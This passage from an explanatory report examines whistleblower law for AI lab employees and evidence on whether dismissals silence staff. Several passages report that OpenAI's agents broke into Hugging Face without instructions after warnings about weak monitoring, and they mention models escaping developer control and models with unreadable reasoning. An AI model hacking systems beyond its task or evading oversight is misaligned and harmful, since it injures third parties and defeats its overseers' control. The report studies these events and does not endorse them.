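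The burden of proof is the same as under the older law. According to the text published by FindLaw, a judge considering a temporary order against a company must also take into account "the chilling effect on other covered employees". So the law recognises harm to colleagues as well as to the person who complained. A company may still discipline that person for unrelated conduct.

SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel, send the reporter monthly updates and pass the reports to officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found that OpenAI's policy contained no commitment to monthly updates or quarterly reports, though the company may provide them in practice. Employees can use the channel to report something they believe in good faith, but they can sue over retaliation only if that belief was also reasonable. Someone with an honest but poorly supported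 worry could therefore use the channel as intended, lose their anonymity and their job, and have no claim under this law.

California can fine an employer up to $10,000 for each act of retaliation, which is trivial for a company with revenue in the billions. A lawsuit is a more serious threat, because an employee who wins can recover damages and legal fees.

### Europe and the federal bill

The EU's whistleblower directive of 2019 protects a wider group, including contractors, job applicants, shareholders and people who help with a report. They need reasonable grounds to believe that the information was true and concerned a breach of EU law in an area the directive covers. They may report within the company or go straight to a public authority. If a whistleblower shows that they reported a breach and then suffered harm at work, the employer must prove that it had a justified reason for its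 action.

The directive also protects some disclosures to the press. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, going to the media or a civil society group may be protected in three situations:

- the person reported the problem and nobody took appropriate action in time;
- they reasonably believe that there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest;
- they reasonably believe that an authority would expose them to retaliation, or that someone may hide or destroy the evidence.

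This is close to the fourth request in the "right to warn" letter, but it protects only reports of breaches, and a court decides whether the conditions were met.

Since August 2026 the directive has also applied to breaches of the EU's AI Act, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Whistleblower Protections*. The Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to reduce serious risks and keep the models secure, so weak security can be a breach of EU law. A researcher dismissed in San Francisco would probably gain little from this, since the national laws of EU countries govern dismissals in the EU.

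The United States has no equivalent federal law. Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the Senate in May 2025. It would protect people who report violations of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could let someone steal advanced AI. They could report to Congress, the Justice Department or their own manager, and workers who suffered retaliation could get back their jobs and double their lost pay, according to Legisletter's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Twenty-two groups wrote in support of the bill, according to *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* from Grassley's office. As of June 2026, the bill had not moved since it was referred to committee on the day it was introduced. It will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes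 it first.

### Four disclosures under these rules

A memo to directors has the best chance of protection. When Aschenbrenner sent his in 2023, section 1102.5 applied only if he had reasonable cause to think that OpenAI's poor security broke a law, and he has not said that he thought so. He would also have had to show that a director counted as someone with authority over him, which is likely but not certain. He would have a better argument in 2026, because SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their published frameworks how they protect unreleased model weights. A memo showing that OpenAI was not following its framework would report a violation of that law. The federal bill would fit his memo even better, since he was warning about theft by foreign actors.

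California law would not have protected him for sending the planning document to three outside researchers, and would not today, because he was asking for comments on ideas, not reporting wrongdoing, and the recipients were private individuals. The federal bill would not change this. For ordinary scientific exchange, an employee can rely only on the company's permission, and should probably get it in writing.

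Messages to a third-party evaluator are in much the same position, even when talking to the evaluator is part of the job, as it was for Korbak. Section 1102.5 protects people whose duties include making disclosures, but only when they disclose to the recipients it lists, and METR is not a government agency. LawAI points out that SB 53 does not protect evaluators themselves from retaliation either. Section 1102.5 does forbid a company to dismiss someone because it fears that what they know will reach a regulator. Korbak might argue that OpenAI did this, but he would need evidence of that fear, and he has not publicly made the claim.

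Leaving private evaluators off the list is defensible, because any group can call itself a safety organisation and some work closely with a company's rivals. Lawmakers could address this by extending protection to disclosures made to evaluators, but only those that a public body has approved or the company has hired. Without such a rule, an employee who tells an evaluator everything they know has less legal protection than one who tells the attorney general the same facts. Going to the attorney general had become a practical option for OpenAI staff by October 2026. Nolan reported that California's attorney general had issued the company an investigative subpoena, so staff who believed it had broken the law could take their concerns to an official inquiry.

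California law did not protect Lemoine's publication of his transcripts, which he released while also speaking to a newspaper. The press is not a permitted recipient, and no statute made it illegal to experiment on a chatbot without its consent. It is less clear whether the law protected his approach to a congressional office. Section 1102.5 might have covered it if he had reported a suspected crime or act of discrimination. LawAI notes that even SB 53's "federal authority" may not include members of Congress. That would be a strange gap, since they are among the people most likely to question AI companies. OpenAI's own policy does list Congress.

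### Dangerous conduct that breaks no law

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few specified things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. LawAI objects that a danger to 49 people would not count. A model that helped a hundred poisoners kill two people each would not count either, because no single incident would be large enough. The definition also excludes an attack that a person directed a model to carry out, unless it involved expert help with such a weapon.

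The wording makes it hard for staff to know whether they are protected. A researcher who thinks a model has a 1% chance of causing a disaster can't easily tell whether that is a "specific and substantial danger", and neither could a lawyer, because courts have had little chance so far to interpret the phrase. New York's general law has no such threshold and covers a significant danger to even one person, so the same warning might be safer to give in New York than in California.

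The Hugging Face break-in showed how high the threshold is in SB 53, California's AI safety law. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the law did not cover the incident. Nobody died, and the damage was far below $1 billion. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen SB 53, which the company had earlier opposed, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

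The two OpenAI employees probably had little legal protection when they warned executives about poor monitoring months before the break-in. No statute required a particular level of monitoring during tests, and the employees would have struggled to show that the tests endangered more than 50 people. Their best argument would have been that OpenAI was breaking a promise in its published framework. After the break-in, an employee could have reported suspected computer crime to the authorities. The law is unsettled on whether a company commits a crime when its software hacks someone without instructions, but an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe that it did.

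Breaching the framework breaks the law, so staff can safely report more when their company promises more safeguards in writing. This also gives a cautious company a reason to promise fewer.

A company can still lawfully build a model whose reasoning nobody can read, which is the risk that most concerned Korbak, Wang and Balesni. An employee who objects relies on the company's own policy for protection. OpenAI's policy protects objections made internally or to a public body, but not those made to researchers at another lab.

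### Rules that came too late

| Rule | In force from | Dismissals before it |
|---|---|---|
| California's ban on exit agreements that stop workers discussing illegal discrimination or harassment | January 2022 | Gebru, Mitchell |
| California's presumption of retaliation within 90 days of a protected complaint | January 2024 | Those two, Lemoine, Chatterjee |
| OpenAI's published policy | October 2024, revised January 2026 | Aschenbrenner, Izmailov |
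| SB 53 | January 2026 | All except Beiermeister and the three researchers |
| EU protection for reports of AI Act breaches | August 2026 | All except the three researchers |
| Federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Not law | All |

Kim came closest to being protected by SB 53, since xAI dismissed him two weeks before the governor signed it. By his account, he did safety work and raised his concerns with the right people inside the company, so he would have been a nearly ideal example of a covered employee. His lawyers have to rely on older statutes, which protect him only if he reasonably suspected that xAI was breaking the law. One of his most specific allegations, that Ba misrepresented a model to avoid European tests, may not help him under those statutes, because section 1102.5 covers violations of local, state and federal rules but not foreign ones.

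## Whether dismissals make remaining staff quieter

Dismissals probably make staff at AI companies more careful about objecting alone and under their own names, but nobody has measured whether staff raise fewer concerns overall. The best evidence of fear comes from interviews, many of them with people in other industries. Employees of AI companies have nonetheless spoken out together several times, although in the largest case their employers approved.

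### What would count as evidence

A company could check its own records for a chilling effect by counting the concerns staff raised before and after a dismissal, then comparing the critic's close colleagues with teams that hardly knew the critic. If concerns fell only among the close colleagues, the dismissal would be the likely cause. AI companies don't publish these counts.

Outsiders mostly see the concerns that reach the public, and these can increase after a dismissal even if fewer employees speak up overall. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 employees have a serious concern in a typical year. Before a dismissal, 100 of them tell a manager and two others tell a reporter. Afterwards, 60 tell a manager and six others tell a reporter. Warnings in the press would triple, even though 36 fewer employees had spoken up.

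People who speak publicly also differ from those who don't. Many have already left or are senior enough to take the risk. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers, partly because a few powerful voices dominate the public debate. An open letter has a similar bias, because it shows who signed but not whether the others were afraid to sign or disagreed with it.

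### Research on silence and retaliation

For *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence* (2003), Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 MBA students who also worked full-time, in fields such as consulting and finance. The most common reason the students gave for keeping quiet at work was fear of being seen as a troublemaker or complainer, which 30% mentioned. A quarter thought speaking up would be futile, and 22.5% feared a punishment such as losing their job or a promotion.

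Dismissal generally harms AI researchers less than most employees because they have high pay and offers from rivals. These advantages protect them less if they get a bad reputation, because a handful of companies do much of the hiring. Pavel Izmailov's quick move to Anthropic shows that an accusation of leaking doesn't always end a career, but dismissal would have been riskier for some of his colleagues. Someone on an H-1B visa, a common US permit for skilled foreign workers, generally has 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country.

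James Detert and Amy Edmondson studied a company more like an AI laboratory, a leading high-technology corporation. *Why Employees Are Afraid to Speak* (2007) reports on interviews with nearly 200 people there, about half of whom felt it was unsafe to speak up. Staff told stories of colleagues who had said something sensitive in public and soon disappeared from the company. Detert and Edmondson treated these stories as collective myths. At AI companies, an unexplained dismissal may therefore go on deterring people long after they have forgotten the details, but staff can also be afraid to speak up at a company that has never punished a critic.

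Surveys that ask people whether they would report wrongdoing probably exaggerate how much fear of retaliation deters them. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. The threat of retaliation was more closely linked to whether people intended to report wrongdoing than to whether they did. Perhaps real wrongdoing makes people angry enough to accept a risk that would deter them in a questionnaire. But safety disputes at AI companies are often disagreements about judgement, and people can talk themselves out of reporting those more easily than theft.

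The cost of losing a job affects whether workers actually report problems. In *The Effect of Retaliation Costs on Employee Whistleblowing*, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) found that workers filed more complaints with the federal workplace safety agency after US states raised unemployment benefits, which reduce the financial loss from dismissal. Unvested shares should have the opposite effect at an AI company, since they make dismissal more expensive, and the sums are far larger than any unemployment benefit.

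Few experiments have tested how people respond to seeing a colleague punished. In *Vicarious Punishment in a Work Setting*, Mel Schnake (1986) hired students for temporary clerical work and let some of them see a co-worker lose pay. Those students then produced more than students who had seen only a threat or nothing. This supports the idea that people learn from a colleague's penalty, but it is limited evidence about whether they speak up less. The students knew that working faster would keep them safe, while an AI researcher whose colleague was dismissed for "mishandling information" has no such clear instruction.

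### Interviews and surveys in the technology industry

Sanna Ali and colleagues (2023), in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, interviewed about two dozen people whose job was to bring ethics into technology products. The interviewees struggled to get attention when a launch was near, and frequent reorganisations broke up the relationships they relied on. They also took a personal risk when they raised a problem, especially if they came from a marginalised group. This fits what Black women at Google said after Timnit Gebru's exit.

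For *It's About Power* (2023), David Widder and colleagues surveyed 115 software engineers about their ethical concerns and interviewed 21. Insecure circumstances and company incentives limited what these engineers did about their concerns, and even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve them. A doctoral project at the University of Manchester also found that AI engineers recognised ethical risks but that workplace culture kept them from acting. The researchers plan a larger survey to test this. These projects describe pressures that exist without any dismissal, so they can't show how much a dismissal adds.

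Employees of the leading laboratories have said more in confidence than in public. In March 2024, *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought* (Perrigo, 2024) covered a report commissioned by the US government, whose co-author called workers' level of concern "difficult to overstate". OpenAI had not yet dismissed Izmailov and Leopold Aschenbrenner, so their cases cannot explain all of the silence. Insiders have also told AIWI that they did not know or trust their company's reporting channels. One expected subtle penalties for using them, not dismissal.

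AIWI has designed an anonymous survey to measure this, with help from Coventry University. It covers the concerns of staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, what stops them from raising those concerns, and which channels they would use. AIWI included questions that only an insider should be able to answer, to keep out impostors without identifying anyone. It has not published results and does not plan to compare companies. It would have to repeat the survey to learn whether staff became quieter after a particular dismissal.

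According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, one company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter after AIWI asked the company's employees whether they supported internal whistleblowing channels.

Independent ratings are easier to find, but they mostly measure what companies have written down. In the Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies all answered that they protected people who reported concerns in good faith. The institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) found major gaps in governance, including whistleblowing policies, at lower-ranked companies such as xAI and Meta. In July 2026, its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, partly because OpenAI worked with a variety of outside testers. Less than three months later, OpenAI dismissed the employee who had been METR's technical contact. The rating may have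 been fair, but staff couldn't learn from it how freely they could talk to those testers.

### Letters and leaks

A dismissal can make colleagues angry enough to speak, as Gebru's exit from Google did when employees petitioned over it. OpenAI employees also publicly embarrassed their chief executive, Sam Altman, weeks after the company dismissed Ryan Beiermeister. In early 2026, Altman announced a contract with the Pentagon just after Anthropic's talks with it had failed. Within hours, nearly 100 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter supporting Anthropic's limits on mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, Hvylya reported, citing *The Atlantic*. Beiermeister's dismissal had therefore not silenced everyone, but the signatories were about 1% of the workforce, and they were objecting to a policy rather than disclosing information.

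Leaks have continued too. AIWI identified 16 cases between March 2025 and February 2026 in which insiders raised AI safety concerns anonymously through journalists. It also followed six whistleblowers who had given their names. Three had founded organisations, one still worked for the company they had raised concerns about, and one had won in court but could not find work. Six prominent people are too few to show how whistleblowers usually fare, but an employee who read about them could see why a source might prefer to stay anonymous.

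More anonymous leaks could mean that staff are less afraid, that they are too afraid to use their names, or just that AI companies employ more people and more reporters cover them. Even if the number of warnings stayed the same, a shift from named criticism to leaks would make the warnings less useful to managers, who cannot ask an anonymous source what exactly went wrong.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

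The largest collective statement came in July 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It had 1,171 signatories by 29 July. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi, 2026) reproduced a count from the previous evening, with staff numbers taken from LinkedIn.

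| Employer | Signatories | Staff on LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

OpenAI's total later rose to 394, or just under 4% of its staff by the same estimate. That is a lot of people to sign a warning about their own industry, but it is poor evidence that they felt free to oppose their employer. The signatories did not ask any company to stop anything, and they included OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer, as well as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Both companies endorsed the petition, according to *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026). Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its language, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

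When akrolsmir (2026) copied the list in *Pacing the Frontier* on 28 July, 267 of the 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter, had withheld their names, even though their own leaders had endorsed the position. Some may have feared a future manager or employer, others online abuse.

Other employees were blunt, including Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, who commented under his own name that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion". Staff could infer that it was acceptable to call the technology dangerous and the race reckless, but not that it was equally safe to criticise a particular release or help an outsider find out what had gone wrong with one. Jasmine Wang, who coined the term "pacing", lost her job about two months later, on grounds unrelated to the petition.

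### After the autumn dismissals at OpenAI

Forlini reported that Wang appealed directly to her former colleagues, writing that she feared the three would not be the last dismissed unless employees took "a stand now". The press reported no open letter or petition from OpenAI's staff in the first ten days after the dismissals, whereas Google employees had organised one for Gebru within two days.

Fear would explain the difference, especially since OpenAI's investigators had reportedly asked to see personal phones. But OpenAI's staff also had less evidence by which to judge the dismissals. Gebru's emails were public almost at once, whereas OpenAI accused the three researchers of breaches that few colleagues could check, and some colleagues probably believed the company. Staff also had less to demand, because a research leader told them in a memo, which NPR obtained from the company, that OpenAI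 "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations. A petition could still have asked for evidence or for the three to get their jobs back.

METR declined to comment on the firings when NPR asked. It relies on OpenAI for access, so it had reason to be careful. A dismissal may therefore make people outside the company quieter too.

Anonymous disclosures continued through October and into November, when sources told Reuters about older warnings. Steady leaks with little public protest are what one would expect if staff were frightened, but the same pattern could occur if most staff trusted the company and a few didn't.

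### Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic

Employees who don't want to risk dismissal can object by leaving. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that this can weaken an organisation, because the people who care most about its decline may leave first, and it then loses their criticism. AI researchers often criticise their employers publicly as they leave. Tech Brew counted at least four senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI who were "loud quitting" in one week of February 2026. One of them, the Anthropic safety researcher Mrinank Sharma, posted a two-page letter.

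Coxon reached many more people. He was 27 and had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. On 8 September 2026 he announced his resignation from Anthropic in seven posts on X. He wrote that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives" (Huamani, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). NPR reported that the Hugging Face break-in had contributed to his decision. By paddo's count, his thread had 169 million views by 13 September, 28 times as many as Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI had drawn (paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

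Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that Coxon left two months before his stock options would have vested. This makes it hard to accuse him of acting for money. It also shows that unvested equity doesn't keep everyone from leaving, though nobody can tell how many colleagues agreed with him but decided to wait.

Anthropic did not immediately comment, but two of its employees publicly agreed with Coxon. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. Amodei then wrote that he agreed with Coxon far more than he disagreed, but he also set out a plan under which Anthropic would keep building, according to paddo.

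Hubinger's reply is better evidence of tolerance than Amodei's. A chief executive can easily be gracious to someone who has already left, but Hubinger still worked there and had just conceded a serious failing in his own area. The press has not reported that Anthropic punished him. Still, neither he nor Coxon seems to have revealed secrets, and Anthropic has warned about the dangers of AI since its founding, so their remarks don't show how the company would treat an employee who gave an evaluator an unwelcome detail or tried to delay a release.

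Amodei's reply may also have given colleagues a different reason to stay quiet. They could conclude that it was safe to say such things but that saying them changed little, since the company agreed with its critic and carried on. In the interviews by Milliken and her colleagues, slightly more people said they kept quiet because speaking up seemed futile than because they feared punishment.

### Companies with few known dismissals

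The press has not reported any dismissal at Anthropic like those at OpenAI. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because such cases are rare everywhere. OpenAI had three disputed episodes between April 2024 and autumn 2026. At the same rate per employee, using the LinkedIn figures, Anthropic would be expected to have had about 1.6. If episodes occur independently, it would still have had about a one in five chance of having none.

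Anthropic may be more tolerant of disagreement, as the replies to Coxon suggest, but it may also have less of it because people who share its outlook choose to work there. Its founders came from OpenAI. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety staff left in 2024, and that Leike and OpenAI co-founder John Schulman moved to Anthropic. Someone who thinks that no company should build such systems is unlikely to apply, and may leave if hired, as Coxon did.

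There was also a selection effect at OpenAI. Sherwood News found that many of the notable people who left after the 2023 board crisis had not signed the letter supporting Altman, while overall turnover stayed low. A workforce that loses its dissenters this way will be quieter even if nobody who remains is afraid, and outsiders will find it very hard to distinguish this from a chilling effect.

Private settlements could also hide disputes. In July 2024 Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the company had routinely put non-disparagement terms in its severance agreements, though it had never tied them to vested equity. He said Anthropic was removing the terms, that people who had signed were free to say so, and that the company would not enforce them against anyone who raised safety concerns. This makes hidden disputes at Anthropic less likely now, but a former employee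 may still prefer to keep an old dispute private.

Companies can also sideline critics without dismissing them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described a pattern at Meta, Google and Twitter, which hired idealistic people to build safeguards and later eliminated their teams in reorganisations. Colleagues can learn from this milder treatment just as they do from a firing. A better test of a company's tolerance of criticism would be to follow employees who had opposed a decision before it was final and see what work they were doing a year later.
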